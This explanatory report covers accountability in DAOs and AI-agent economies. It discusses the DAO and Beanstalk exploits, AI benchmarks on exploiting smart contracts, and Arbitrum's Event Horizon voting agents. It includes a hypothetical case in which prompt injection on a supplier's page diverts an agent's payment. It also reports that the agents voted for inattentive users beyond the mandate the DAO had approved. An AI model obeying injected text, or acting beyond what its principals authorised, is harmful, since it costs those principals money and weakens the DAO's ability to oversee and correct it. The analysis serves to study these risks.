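# Accountability in AI-driven decentralised governance and automated economies: the main proposals and how they have fared

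## What accountability requires, and how DAOs and agent economies work

A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is a group whose members hold money in common and run part of their affairs through software. Members vote on proposals, and programs on a public ledger count the votes and move the money. Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2023), in *The Hidden Shortcomings of (D)AOs*, cite an estimate that DAOs managed 12 billion dollars in assets in early 2023. Some DAOs run currency exchanges or lending services, while others fund open-source software, pay for scientific research or invest in start-ups.

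Developers have begun to give AI agents a part in this work. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as making payments or casting votes, rather than only producing text. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Other developers are building markets, often called agent economies, in which agents trade with one another.

When a company's treasurer misspends money, the board can demand reasons, dismiss the treasurer and go to court. In a DAO, it can be unclear who answers for a loss and to whom, because there may be no board, members may go by strings of characters instead of names, and a language model may have cast the deciding vote.

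### Accountability as a relation

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), an article on the institutions of the European Union, defines accountability as a relation between an actor, such as a minister or an agency, and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences such as fines, civil remedies, a forced resignation or a veto on the decision. This definition is narrower than the common use of "accountability" to mean good conduct in general. The forum need not impose the consequences itself. An ombudsman who finds mismanagement, for example, usually has to leave enforcement to parliament. But consequences must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only volunteering information.

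This definition excludes transparency and participation, both of which DAOs have in abundance. *Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025), a survey of DAOs and their troubles, lists the public record of votes and payments among the features that support accountability. For Bovens, open records are only a prerequisite, since nobody in particular has to read them. Participation gives members a say before a decision, whereas accountability requires somebody to answer for the result afterwards.

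The first condition to check is attribution, which means that someone can tie an act to a person or organisation that answers for it. Bovens could assume that everyone knew who the actor was, but that assumption fails on a ledger full of pseudonyms. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, who likewise starts from "establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility". The second condition is explanation, which means that people can obtain and check the record of an act and the reasons for it. The third is judgement, which requires a body with the standing, time and competence to assess the act.

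Bovens treats consequences as a single element, but with software it helps to separate correction from redress, because either can easily happen without the other. Correction means that someone can stop or reverse the act, or withdraw the actor's powers. Redress means that someone able to pay can compensate those harmed. A DAO might cut off a faulty agent within minutes but have nobody who can compensate the people it harmed. An insurer might also compensate people for an act that nobody can undo.

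### One proposal, from forum post to payment

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers store in identical copies. They accept new entries only under shared rules, and no central authority can change old ones. Money on the ledger is held at addresses, and whoever has an address's private key, a secret number, can spend the money there. A smart contract is a program stored on the blockchain that runs as written and can hold and move funds. A DAO's treasury usually consists of one or more smart contracts.

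Suppose a DAO runs a currency exchange, and one of its members wants 200,000 dollars from the treasury to pay for a security audit. (All figures here are invented.) The DAO has issued 100 million governance tokens. Each token carries one vote and can be traded, so anyone can buy votes.

The member first posts the idea on a web forum, where others question the price or the choice of auditor. Uniswap, one of the largest exchanges of this sort, calls this stage a temperature check. Many DAOs then hold a poll on a website such as Snapshot, which costs voters nothing because the votes stay off the blockchain. But Balietti and colleagues point out that somebody must then choose to honour the result.

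A binding vote takes place on the blockchain. The proposal now contains an exact instruction to send a set number of tokens from the treasury to the auditor's address, and members have some days to vote on it. Few vote directly. Most DAOs let holders lend their voting power to a delegate, which can be a person, organisation or program. The delegate votes with that power but cannot pass it on. In many systems, holders who want to vote directly must first delegate to themselves, and some evidently miss this step. At ENS, a service that gives blockchain addresses readable names, Feichtinger and colleagues found that almost 30 per cent of the votes on an average day came from accounts with no voting power.

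The vote counts only if it reaches a quorum, the minimum voting power that must take part. If the quorum is 4 million tokens and 3.9 million vote in favour, the auditor gets nothing. According to *Unveiling the Impact of Delegated Voting on Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, DAOs often miss their quorum, and a growing number have adopted delegation for that reason.

If this proposal passes, a timelock imposes a delay, typically of a few days, before the contract executes it. Members who spot a trick in the instruction can use that time to withdraw their funds or, if the contracts allow it, cancel the payment. After the delay, the contract pays, and no bank or administrator can reverse the payment.

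The auditor charges in dollars, but the treasury holds a token whose price moves, so the smart contract needs the current price to pay the right amount. It cannot look up the price itself and depends on an oracle, a mechanism that reports facts about the outside world to a smart contract. If the oracle is wrong, the contract will pay the wrong amount. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a loss of $1.78 million at the lending service Moonwell after its oracle was misconfigured. A change to the oracle was labelled as co-authored by an AI tool, although Moonwell's own account of the incident did not blame AI-written code.

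### Low turnout and concentrated votes

The usual argument for bringing AI into this process starts from low turnout, though estimates of turnout depend on how it is counted. Balietti and colleagues collect three estimates from earlier work. In the first, 1 to 2 per cent of eligible voters took part in the most recent votes that one study covered. In the second, less than 10 per cent of tokens were voted at Uniswap and at the lending service Compound. The third, from *Centralized Governance in Decentralized Organizations* (Cong, Rabetti and colleagues, 2024), is an average participation rate of 6.3 per cent, against 70 to 80 per cent in traditional corporations.

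These figures measure different things. Turnout can be the share of holders who vote, the share of delegates who vote, or the share of delegated voting power that is used. Feichtinger and colleagues show that the share of voting power is typically highest, because large voters are the most active. If holders also count as taking part when their delegate votes, about 60 per cent of ENS holders took part in an average vote, although very few voted themselves. A DAO with low direct turnout may therefore still represent its members through delegates.

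The problem is that delegates can mainly represent one large holder. At Compound and Uniswap, delegates who drew at least half their voting power from a single holder, in many cases themselves, controlled about nine-tenths of the votes or more.

The concentration of voting power is less open to dispute, since anyone can compute it from the ledger. Feichtinger and colleagues examined 21 DAOs as of 31 January 2023, excluding tokens held in smart contracts or at exchanges. Fewer than ten delegates held a majority of the voting power in 17 of the DAOs, and three or fewer held a majority in 12.

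| DAO | Token holders | Largest holders needed for a majority of tokens | Delegates | Largest delegates needed for a majority of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniswap | 368,193 | 30 | 27,805 | 11 |
| Compound | 208,049 | 25 | 4,807 | 6 |
| ENS | 64,290 | 94 | 11,834 | 19 |
| Gitcoin | 31,595 | 42 | 6,341 | 10 |
| Instadapp | 3,469 | 2 | 32 | 2 |

*Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) gives later counts of 16 delegates for Uniswap and 13 for Compound. These counts would mean that power has spread modestly if the two studies exclude the same accounts, but they may not.

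Concentrated voting power also seems to harm DAOs. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance*, a peer-reviewed study in *Management Science*, followed 570 DAOs from 2020 to 2024. When a DAO's voting power was one standard deviation more concentrated, its deposited assets grew 3.9 percentage points more slowly the following week. This is a correlation, but the study suggests a mechanism. A large holder can gain privately from a harmful proposal, though its own tokens lose value when the platform suffers. The danger is greatest at a middling stake, large enough to win votes easily but too small for the holder to bear most of the loss. Growth in the data was lowest at such stakes.

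Giving each person one vote, an obvious remedy, fails because of the Sybil attack, in which someone gains influence by posing as many participants. Opening a thousand addresses costs little, whereas someone who wanted a thousand times the influence under token voting would have to buy a thousand times as many tokens.

Another option is an AI agent that could read every proposal and alert its principal to those that matter, or vote according to preferences the principal has set, even at night or during holidays. Balietti and colleagues expect this to end low participation, but they worry that people would have little control over what happens and that an agent confined to one DAO's affairs could miss changes in the wider economy.

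The table suggests that even AI voters that work perfectly would leave most of the power with the largest holders, as long as each token carries one vote. If every Uniswap holder had voted in January 2023, the number of parties needed for a majority would have risen from 11 to 30, out of 368,193. At Instadapp it would have stayed at two. AI voters can still do a good deal to reduce apathy, and they may help a DAO reach its quorum.

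More votes would not make it clearer who is voting, either. In *Who to regulate?*, a 2026 European Central Bank working paper, Born, Gati and colleagues used data from 2022 and 2023 to try to identify the leading voters in four large DeFi protocols (financial services that run on smart contracts). Even after searching the web by hand for each pseudonym, they could not identify about a third of the voters, so attribution was already weak before any of the voters were machines.

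### Advising, voting and executing

How much an agent adds to these difficulties depends on its role in the process. It may only advise, summarising a proposal and recommending a vote before a person decides. It may vote or divide up a budget using power that people have delegated to it. Or it may hold a key or spending permission that lets it execute without a vote, paying when its model indicates that a payment is due.

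Surveys of the field rank agents by how freely they act. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) sorts systems into five patterns, from read-only analysis to agents that sign transactions alone and groups of agents that work together. Xia and colleagues distinguish assistive, semi-automatic and automatic agents. For accountability, an agent's position in the decision matters at least as much as its freedom. A bad vote still has to get past the other voters, the quorum and the timelock, while a bad payment by an agent with its own key faces none of these checks. The boundaries are not sharp, since a delegate who follows the AI's recommendation every time has effectively handed over the vote.

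So far, few projects claim to let agents govern. The survey *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which its authors have since extended with data to 1 September 2026, classified 855 blockchain projects that involve AI and have a traded token. Of these, 750 had a usable description, 91 descriptions mentioned governance, and 44 did so in a sentence that also mentioned an agent. The authors read all 44 and found that in 23 the token simply gave its holders votes while the agent was the product on sale, and 11 concerned rules for agents. Only 10 described agents that take part in governing, including a voting delegate called Governatooorr and a venture fund led by an agent.

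The tokens of those ten projects were together worth 1.39 billion dollars, or 9 per cent of the value of all the classified projects. Almost all of that belongs to Internet Computer, a general-purpose blockchain whose description refers only vaguely to organisations of agents. Without it, the figure drops to 50 million dollars, about 0.3 per cent of the total. A token's market value is also what traders will pay for it, which can be far from the sum an agent controls. The count relies on how projects describe themselves, so some of the ten may have no working agent. It also leaves out projects without a token, and a separate search of public code found 441 of these.

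### A payment that goes wrong

A small retailer might use an AI agent to buy product photographs from suppliers' websites, with permission on the blockchain to spend up to 500 dollars a day. Someone plants a line on one supplier's page, addressed to purchasing agents, saying that the payment address has changed. This is prompt injection, in which text placed in an AI system's input makes it follow someone other than its principal. The agent sends 400 dollars to the new address. The contract allows the payment because it is under the limit, and every program involved has run as written.

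Algithami explains that such a mistake does more harm on a blockchain than elsewhere on the internet because payments are final and whoever holds the key controls the money. Software that sends a weather service the wrong request gets a useless answer and can try again.

The payment can be traced to the retailer through its address on the ledger, but the thief's address doesn't reveal who the thief is. Whether the retailer, the agent's developer or the careless supplier should bear the loss is a legal question, and it is harder to answer when the agent has no company behind it.

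The ledger also provides only part of the explanation. Anyone can look up the amount and time of the payment, but the ledger doesn't record the planted sentence. To find it, the retailer needs the agent's own logs and a reason to trust them. Two techniques may eventually help with that trust. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic proof that a statement is true which reveals nothing else. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected part of a processor meant to keep its contents hidden from the machine's owner. Either could support a claim about which program ran, but not show that the program should have relied on the web page.

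The retailer has no obvious place to take the dispute for judgement. A marketplace might have an arbitrator, and a court might hear the case if the retailer could name a defendant, but 400 dollars will not cover much of the cost of going to court.

The retailer cannot correct the payment, but it can correct the agent by withdrawing its permission at once. A stricter design would have split the key using multi-party computation, which lets several parties compute a result without showing one another their inputs, so that no payment could be sent without a second machine approving it. This protects against a stolen key, but it protects against a deceived agent only if the second machine checks the address and does not read the page that deceived the agent.

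Compensation depends on whether anyone set money aside beforehand. If the supplier had posted a bond, a deposit that a participant loses if it is found to have broken a rule, the retailer could claim against it, provided the rules covered tampering with a web page. Otherwise the retailer bears the loss, and the only safeguard that helped is the daily limit, which capped further theft that day at 100 dollars.

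## Losses through valid transactions: The DAO in 2016 and Beanstalk in 2022

In the retailer example, every program ran as written and the money still went to a thief. The same thing happened on a far larger scale in two real cases, neither of which involved AI.

### The DAO

The DAO, which took the general term as its name, was an investment fund without managers. The start-up Slock.it wrote its code, which ran on Ethereum, a blockchain then less than a year old. In a sale that ended in May 2016, investors exchanged roughly 150 million dollars' worth of ether, Ethereum's currency, for tokens that let them vote on the projects the fund would back.

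Members of The DAO who disagreed with the majority could leave and take their share of the ether into a new fund. The contract paid out each share before recording the payment. On 17 June 2016 someone exploited this flaw to collect the same share repeatedly, moving about 3.6 million ether, which was nearly a third of the fund and then worth about 50 million dollars. Anyone could watch this happen on the ledger, but The DAO had no way to pause, and changing its code would have required a vote.

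The attacker couldn't spend the ether at once because the rules locked money in a new fund for several weeks. During that time, volunteers called the White Hat Group used the same fault to move most of the remaining ether into safekeeping, while others argued about what to do.

People disagreed about whether a theft had even taken place, and no court ever decided the question. Under The DAO's terms, its code took precedence over any description of it in ordinary language. Someone claiming to be the attacker relied on this in an open letter, calling the ether a reward that the code allowed, although nobody could confirm who wrote the letter. If the code was the whole agreement, the attacker had kept to it. Others replied that investors had agreed to let members withdraw only their own share, and only once, and that a programming mistake could not change that agreement.

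Ethereum's developers, and most of the people running its computers, settled it in practice on 20 July by adopting a hard fork, a change to the blockchain's shared rules that older software rejects. The fork moved the ether into a contract for refunds. Holders could claim one ether for every 100 tokens, the original sale price, according to Unchained (2026). DL News reported in January 2026 that about 75,000 ether, by then worth more than 220 million dollars, remained unclaimed and would go towards making Ethereum more secure.

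The case for the fork was that it returned money to people who had clearly lost it, while the money could still be recovered. It also kept one thief from holding more than 4 per cent of all ether. Nobody had to accept the change, and people who objected kept running the old software on a blockchain now called Ethereum Classic, where the attacker kept the proceeds.

The objectors thought a ledger was worth little if a majority could rewrite it whenever enough money was at stake, and they expected governments or powerful holders to ask for the next rewrite. Several leading Ethereum developers had also served as curators of The DAO, screening the projects it could pay, which made them poor judges of whether to rescue it. The expected series of rewrites did not follow, but this also meant that later victims did not get the same help. When an accident in November 2017 froze more than 500,000 ether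 in wallets made by the company Parity, Ethereum's community declined to restore it. The fork now looks like a one-off rescue of a very large fund rather than a procedure that victims can rely on.

Explanation was the only one of the five conditions met from the start, because the ledger showed exactly how the money had moved. Attribution was not met, because no court has established who the attacker was. Ethereum's community later provided judgement, correction and redress, but not under any rule that The DAO's members had agreed beforehand.

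### Beanstalk

Beanstalk, another service on Ethereum, issued a stablecoin called Bean, a token meant to stay worth one dollar. People who deposited assets with Beanstalk received votes in proportion to their deposits. Most proposals took days to pass, but a two-thirds majority could carry one out as soon as 24 hours after it was submitted.

The attacker combined this emergency rule with a flash loan, which a borrower takes out and repays within a single blockchain transaction. If the borrower can't repay, the whole transaction is undone, including the loan, so the lender takes very little risk and can lend a stranger hundreds of millions of dollars without collateral. The borrower holds the money only for an instant, but that was long enough at Beanstalk because the contract counted voting power at the moment of the vote.

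On 16 April 2022 the attacker submitted a proposal to hand over Beanstalk's assets. The next day, the attacker used a single transaction to borrow money, deposit it in return for a controlling share of the votes, pass the proposal, collect the assets and repay the loans. The loans included about 350 million dollars in one token, according to *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit* by the security company CertiK.

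Members could have read the proposal during the 24-hour wait, but a proposal with no support looks harmless. The votes that passed it did not exist until the last moment, and nobody could step in between the vote and the payment.

Beanstalk lost far more than the attacker gained. On the day of the attack, CoinDesk (2022) reported a loss of 182 million dollars. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI, 2022), Beanstalk Farms, the group that ran the project, put the attacker's profit at about 76 million. Much of the difference was in Beanstalk's own tokens. Its token Bean fell from one dollar to about ten cents after the assets backing it were gone, so holders lost value that the attacker never received.

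Beanstalk Farms first offered the attacker a bounty for returning 90 per cent of the money, Morris (2022) reported in *Hackers stole $182 million in crypto*. According to Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack*, it had no venture capital investors who might have covered the loss. It therefore tried to borrow. From 6 June it offered lenders 77 million tokens at a dollar each, enough to replace the stolen assets other than Beanstalk's own tokens. Lenders would be repaid from a third of any new Beans the system created.

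Under terms that Beanstalk (2022) published in May, existing holders kept their nominal balances, but in the form of "Unripe" tokens. Each token was a proportional claim on the assets that came in as lenders paid and Beanstalk repaid them, as Beanstalk Farms (2022) explained. Holders' recoveries therefore depended on how much outsiders would lend and whether Beanstalk grew. The service reopened on 6 August 2022, nearly four months after the attack. Beanstalk was still managing Unripe holdings in July 2024, according to the timeline in its documentation.

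Beanstalk's loss could also be explained, but it could not be attributed to anyone. Correction came too late, because the operators paused the system and removed voting from the blockchain only after the money had left. Holders then voted on what to do next in Snapshot polls. Redress was uncertain and slow, and it came from new lenders rather than from anyone responsible for the loss.

### Snapshots, timelocks and emergency councils

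In both cases, the complete public record did not stop the payment because nobody had both the time and the power under the rules to refuse it. DAOs have since adopted three main fixes.

A fairly exact remedy for flash loans is to count each holder's voting power as of a moment before voting opens. This technique is called a snapshot, and the Snapshot website is named after it. Flash-loaned tokens are useless under this rule, because the borrower has to return them within the same transaction and holds none when the snapshot is taken. The drawback is that people who have since sold their tokens can still vote, with nothing at stake, while the buyers can't vote with them.

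Snapshots also don't stop someone who buys votes in advance and keeps them. In July 2024 a group of large holders at Compound narrowly won a vote to put about 24 million dollars' worth of the treasury's tokens into the group's own product. The group then negotiated with other members and dropped the plan before the transfer took effect, during the kind of delay that a timelock is meant to provide.

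But the delay slows repairs as well as attacks. In September 2021, a faulty update caused Compound to distribute tens of millions of dollars' worth of tokens by mistake. Its developers soon identified the problem, but any fix required about a week of voting and waiting. A delay also helps little if nobody reads the proposal, as Beanstalk's members found.

Many DAOs have therefore added an emergency council, a small group that can act faster than a vote. At Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, token holders elect a council of twelve, and any nine of them together can change the contracts immediately. This provides the means of correction that The DAO and Beanstalk lacked, but it also gives nine people, or a thief with nine of their keys, power over everyone else's money. A government could also pressure the council's members.

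Some councils have only a veto, which is safer because they can cancel payments but not make them, so they can't empty the treasury. They can still block decisions that most members want, perhaps including a decision to abolish the council. The members then need to hold the council to account through elections, published reasons and term limits. A DAO that set out to do without managers therefore ends up appointing a few, and the best it can do is keep their powers narrow and make their conduct easy to check.

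### AI systems as attackers and defenders

The attackers in 2016 and 2022 exploited faults in code and rules that anyone could read. AI systems can now find some faults of this kind. In a project by Anthropic and the research programme MATS, published in December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues tested ten models on 405 contracts that real attackers had exploited. The models between them exploited 207 of the contracts in simulation.

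The models may have learned of older attacks during training, so attacks from after their training data ended are better evidence. Three models together succeeded in 19 of 34 such cases, worth up to 4.6 million dollars, but two contracts accounted for 92 per cent of the money.

The team then ran two of the models on 2,849 recent contracts with no known faults. Both found two new faults, worth 3,694 dollars in all, and one model's search cost 3,476 dollars, only slightly less than that. The researchers tried to warn the developers, but one did not reply and they found no way to contact the other. Four days after the discovery, a real attacker used the second fault to take about 1,000 dollars.

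AI agents seem to be better at attack than at defence. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes a test built on faults from past audits. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0 per cent at exploiting the faults, against 33.3 per cent for GPT-5, which is about six months older. The best results in the first version were 45.6 per cent for finding faults and 41.5 per cent for fixing them, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*. OpenAI observed that an attacking agent has a clear goal and can keep trying until the money is gone, whereas an auditing agent sometimes stops after finding one fault.

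Auditors have disputed how much these scores mean. OpenZeppelin (2026), an audit firm, reviewed the test and found at least four faults labelled as severe that nobody could exploit in practice. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) tested agents on 22 real attacks that took place after every tested model's release. Agents detected up to 65 per cent of the faults but failed in all 110 attempts to carry out an attack without hints. Zhou works at BlockSec, another security firm, and such firms have an interest in showing that clients still need human auditors. Even so, the paper's test is stricter than both OpenAI's and the one Xiao and colleagues ran, which gave agents the contract's source code and balances and up to eight tries at each case.

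Newer models are still better at attack than repair. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 541 past attacks, using separate subsets for exploitation and repair. The top agent scored 43.7 per cent on exploitation when told where the fault was, 37.5 per cent on detection and 23.4 per cent on repair. A successful repair had to block the attack and leave ordinary transactions working, and agents often managed only the first. Gemini 3.1 Pro's repairs blocked 98.9 per cent of the attacks, but only 1.1 per cent of the repairs also let all the legitimate transactions through.

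Remembering published attacks probably explains some of the agents' success on old cases, but not all of it. *Beyond Copying* (2026) altered 203 public cases so that an attack needed different steps or inputs, and found that agents could adapt even when the original attack failed.

Models are also still improving. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes tests by Anthropic on ordinary software, in which Claude Opus 4.5 found five of 21 known bugs and the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Of the nine bugs that no model remembered from training, Opus 4.5 found one and Mythos 5.2 found five. Opus 4.5 was the strongest model in the December 2025 study of smart contracts, so that study's results may well understate what agents can do now.

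In the same tests, Claude Mythos 5 found 11 of the 21 bugs from the code alone, but 20 when the researchers also told it which rule the code was supposed to obey. This is encouraging for defenders, because developers know what their contract is meant to do, while an attacker may have to guess. Developers can use that advantage before release, when a fault is still easy to fix.

After a contract is released, attackers have an easier job than defenders. *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input* (2026) points out that an attacker needs only one profitable fault, while defenders have to check every finding by hand, and that publishing source code for transparency gives attackers' agents material to search. A defender who finds the fault first may still be unable to repair it. Of the 541 attacked contracts that Huang and colleagues collected, only 153 had a design that allowed the code to be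 replaced. For the rest, defenders could only rescue the money or urge users to withdraw it before someone else noticed the fault.

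## AI voters with real voting power: Event Horizon at Arbitrum, 2024 to 2025

Arbitrum, the network whose elected council can change its contracts in an emergency, has also let AI agents vote with a large block of its tokens. The agents came from Event Horizon, a four-person team that originally asked for the votes so it could share them among people.

### Seven million borrowed votes

Arbitrum's governance token is ARB. In September 2024 the DAO lent Event Horizon the voting power of 7 million ARB from its treasury for one year, enough to make it roughly the 15th largest delegate. Event Horizon argued for the loan in *Delegate to Voter Enfranchisement Pool* (2024). It said that someone with $500 worth of ARB has little reason to vote, because so few tokens will not affect the result, but might find voting worthwhile if they could help steer a large pool.

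Anyone who cleared a check against Sybil attacks could claim a free pass to vote in the pool. The pool cast all 7 million votes for whichever side won among the pass holders who took part. If ten people voted, six could decide how the whole pool voted. Event Horizon considered this an attraction, since low turnout gave each voter more influence and others a reason to join.

The DAO kept some safeguards. The tokens stayed in a wallet that only a committee could open, so Event Horizon could vote with them but not sell them. Any three of the committee's five members could turn the pool's vote into an abstention, although one of the five came from Event Horizon. The DAO could also recall the tokens through a Snapshot poll, without a binding vote on the blockchain. Event Horizon received a grant of 200,000 ARB, then worth about $100,000, and promised to report on turnout twice a year.

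Few people voted in the pool. About seven typically voted before the loan, according to Event Horizon (2024). The average was 15.2 over five proposals in the autumn and about 18 by early December. *Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance*, a later account of the case, gives the target as 2,625. In its half-way report, *The mission*, Event Horizon put average turnout for the first six months at 10 to 15 and called it "not good". With 15 people voting, each directed the voting power of about 467,000 of the DAO's ARB on average.

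### From voters to agents

Event Horizon concluded from talking to its users that they wanted a say but not the work. A conscientious voter had to read long forum threads, join calls and often vote twice on the same proposal. About halfway through the year, the team therefore gave each user an AI agent to do this work.

Users set up an agent in a couple of minutes by answering questions about their priorities, such as whether the DAO should aim for revenue or pay for public goods. The agent then voted on each proposal the way it predicted its user would. At first it used only the user's preferences and the proposal's text, but Event Horizon soon added the forum discussion and later some news feeds. Users could see in advance how their agent would vote, ask for its reasons and override it by chat, though one early user failed at every attempt and asked for instructions.

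Each agent received a small share of the pool's voting power, which Event Horizon's *Agentic Governance Initiative* calls a micro-delegation. The term is a little misleading, because the pool still voted as one block. If an agent was outvoted inside the pool, its share went to the side it had opposed. Event Horizon hoped to split the block in proportion to its users' votes, but this required a change to Arbitrum's voting contract.

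Turnout rose from about 10 voters to 150 within two weeks. Event Horizon counted the agents' votes as participation, arguing that it doesn't matter who casts a vote as long as it expresses the user's wishes. It asked delegates whether they would prefer 10 people voting by hand or 10,000 agents that matched their users' preferences 90 per cent of the time.

The answer depends on whether the agents err independently or share a bias. Suppose that 4,500 of the 10,000 users support a proposal and 5,500 oppose it. If each agent independently has a one-in-ten chance of misjudging its user, most of the mistakes cancel out. About 4,600 agents vote in favour and the proposal still fails. But if the agents share a bias towards approval, all 1,000 mistakes could be opponents misread as supporters, and the proposal would pass by 5,500 votes to 4,500. A pool that votes as one block would then cast all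 its tokens in favour.

Shared biases are a concern when one team builds all the agents. Event Horizon called the lack of difference between agents one of the technology's greatest limits, and said that instructions alone produced only subtle differences in how they reasoned. When its agents voted on a software upgrade at Scroll, another DAO, Event Horizon reported 160 of 161 ballots in favour. People might also have agreed on that upgrade, and the agents did disagree in Event Horizon's *AGV Council Compensation Calibration* (2025), a poll on pay for council members at Arbitrum, which ended with 229 votes for, 123 against and 32 abstentions.

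None of these totals measures whether an agent voted as its user wanted. Event Horizon intended to ask users afterwards and to treat continued use as a sign of satisfaction. But an agent keeps voting until somebody stops it, so by that second measure a user who has forgotten about it looks as satisfied as one who checks every vote. In *DAO-AI*, Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues (2025) tested an AI voter on more than 3,000 past proposals by comparing its decisions with the actual results. That is a useful test of whether an agent's judgement is sensible, but an agent that always sided with the majority would do well on it even if its user disagreed with the majority.

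### Who was behind the agents

Around the time of the switch, someone used multiple identities to influence a vote in the pool. Event Horizon suspected a delegate of trying to make trouble. It disabled the ordinary voting buttons and sent all votes through the agents, so even users who had already decided had to tell an agent how to vote. It also began blocking services that hide a user's location and searching users' chats for signs that one person was running several agents. It could freeze any group that looked suspicious.

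These measures probably made cheating harder, but they also let the team running the agents read every conversation and decide whose votes counted. Event Horizon admitted that its approach was more centralised but thought this acceptable, because users had not paid for their voting power and had no right to it. Later proposals for personal voting agents are designed to keep users' preferences private.

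Other delegates could not check who the users were. SEEDGov, a delegate organisation, pointed out that only 18 people had voted in December and asked who controlled the 187 agents now active. Another delegate objected that people who already had a lot of voting power could join the pool and gain more, and that users without any ARB would lose nothing if the DAO made a bad decision.

The agents gave reasons, which Event Horizon summarised on the forum. In one summary, it reported 79 votes for and 17 against, and described a handful of the votes against as "forced votes", apparently ones that users had dictated. If so, nearly all the other votes were the agents' own judgement. The team also published a debate between two agents, Alice and Bob, about lowering Arbitrum's quorum, with each side's conviction scored out of 100. The opponents' score rose from 60 to 80 after the debate because proposed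 amendments had met many of their concerns, so it is unclear what the score measured.

To calm worries about its size, Event Horizon offered to abstain from contentious votes that its pool was likely to decide. This would have removed most of the danger, but also most of the influence that was supposed to attract people. The pool would then have been useful mainly for helping proposals reach the quorum, since abstentions count towards it.

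### The DAO takes the votes back

Soon after the switch, one delegate objected that the DAO had lent the votes to people who had views to express, and that agents voting for uninterested users were a different project. He wanted a new vote. Event Horizon replied that telling an agent to vote "yes" was the same as pressing "yes". That is true when a user gives a direct instruction, but the agents were meant to vote when users had given none.

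The matter first came to a vote in May 2025, when L2BEAT, a group that monitors networks such as Arbitrum and also serves as a delegate, made a formal proposal. L2BEAT had supported the original loan and thought the move to agents was a good idea, but it objected that the DAO had never approved the move. The proposal offered three options: keep the loan at 7 million ARB, cut it to 100,000 ARB, or end it.

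Delegates who wanted to end the loan mostly objected that the project had departed from its mandate. If it could keep 7 million votes after changing its purpose, they argued, other projects might try the same. They also had little evidence to judge the new purpose by. The DAO had asked for turnout figures without saying what turnout would count as success, and some delegates complained that they were still waiting for the full report. They wanted the number of voters on every proposal and a breakdown by ARB holdings.

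In the discussion of Event Horizon's wider plans for AI, a delegate called cp0x made a more basic objection. He argued that AI should advise and people should decide, because people also make mistakes but are responsible for them. Event Horizon answered that each agent was a proxy for a person, who could correct it at any time. But that person was usually unknown to the DAO and had nothing at stake. The same was true of the people who had used the pool before the agents were introduced, so the objection counts against lending votes to anonymous users at least as much as against AI.

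The best practical argument for leaving the votes in place was that they helped proposals reach the quorum. Arbitrum was about to lower the quorum for changes to its basic rules from 5 to 4.5 per cent of votable tokens, because proposals were struggling to reach it. A delegate called JoJo calculated that removing Event Horizon's votes would cancel about a quarter of the benefit. Event Horizon also presented its pool as a neutral source of votes for meeting the quorum. Entropy, another organisation active in the DAO, abstained because it wanted to delay removing the votes by a week, until after the vote on the quorum.

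This worry was reasonable in the short term, but a quorum is meant to show that enough members care about a decision. If the treasury lends tokens and agents vote with them automatically, the DAO can reach its quorum without any more members paying attention. Some delegates suggested passing the tokens to people who already voted regularly. By October 2025 the DAO was instead considering tying the quorum to the amount of voting power holders had delegated.

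Continuing on a smaller scale won more support. Delegates who had tried the agents called them responsive and helpful, and some users had found them useful for following proposals in their own language. Explaining its vote, L2BEAT argued that 100,000 ARB would keep the experiment going without making the pool worth capturing. A few delegates would have preferred 500,000 or a million ARB, but neither amount was an option.

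Event Horizon backed L2BEAT's proposal and left the size of the loan to the delegates. Its pool also voted for the cut, with 189 votes for 100,000 ARB, 25 for no change, 3 for ending the loan and 1 abstention. LobbyFi, a service that sells the use of delegated votes, said it would auction its own block of votes on the question, with an immediate purchase price of 2.5 ether, unless members raised strong objections. This meant that someone with no interest in Event Horizon's mandate could buy votes in the decision about it.

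The cut to 100,000 ARB received the most votes, with more than 3 per cent of the votable tokens cast. The wallet's keepers then began returning 6.9 million ARB to the treasury. Judgement and correction both worked, and the formal process took only about two weeks. But it started months after the agents did, and only because one delegate made the effort to start it. Attribution was weaker, since the DAO knew who ran the agents but not whom they represented, and the explanations left out the figures that delegates most wanted. Redress was hardly tested, because nobody traced a financial loss to the agents' votes and L2BEAT's options concerned the borrowed tokens rather than the grant.

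### What happened to the pool

*Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance* gives a different ending, in which the loan expired around September 2025 and the DAO chose not to renew it. But the DAO had already recalled almost 99 per cent of the tokens by then. The paper treats the case as evidence that time limits make AI projects accountable. Although the original loan did have a time limit, the DAO's power to recall the tokens early made the project accountable.

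The pool also kept voting after September. In July 2025, hvax.eth's poll *Consolidate Idle USDC to the ATMC's Stablecoin Balance* (2025) had drawn 222 votes. Event Horizon's *DVP Quorum* poll (2025) drew 378 in October, and its *AGV* council election poll (2025) drew 385 between 27 November and 3 December. These totals count votes inside the pool, so they do not show whether the pool still held its last 100,000 ARB.

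Turnout had thus grown after the pool lost nearly all its power. This would be surprising if the voters were people, especially as Event Horizon had first tried to attract them with influence, but it is much less surprising for agents, because an agent set up in the spring can still be voting in the winter without further effort from anyone. In April 2026, Event Horizon's *Transfer 6,000 ETH and Idle Stablecoins from the Treasury* (2026) closed without a single vote. It seems more likely that the agents had stopped running than that hundreds of users had separately lost interest.

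### Relying on one supplier

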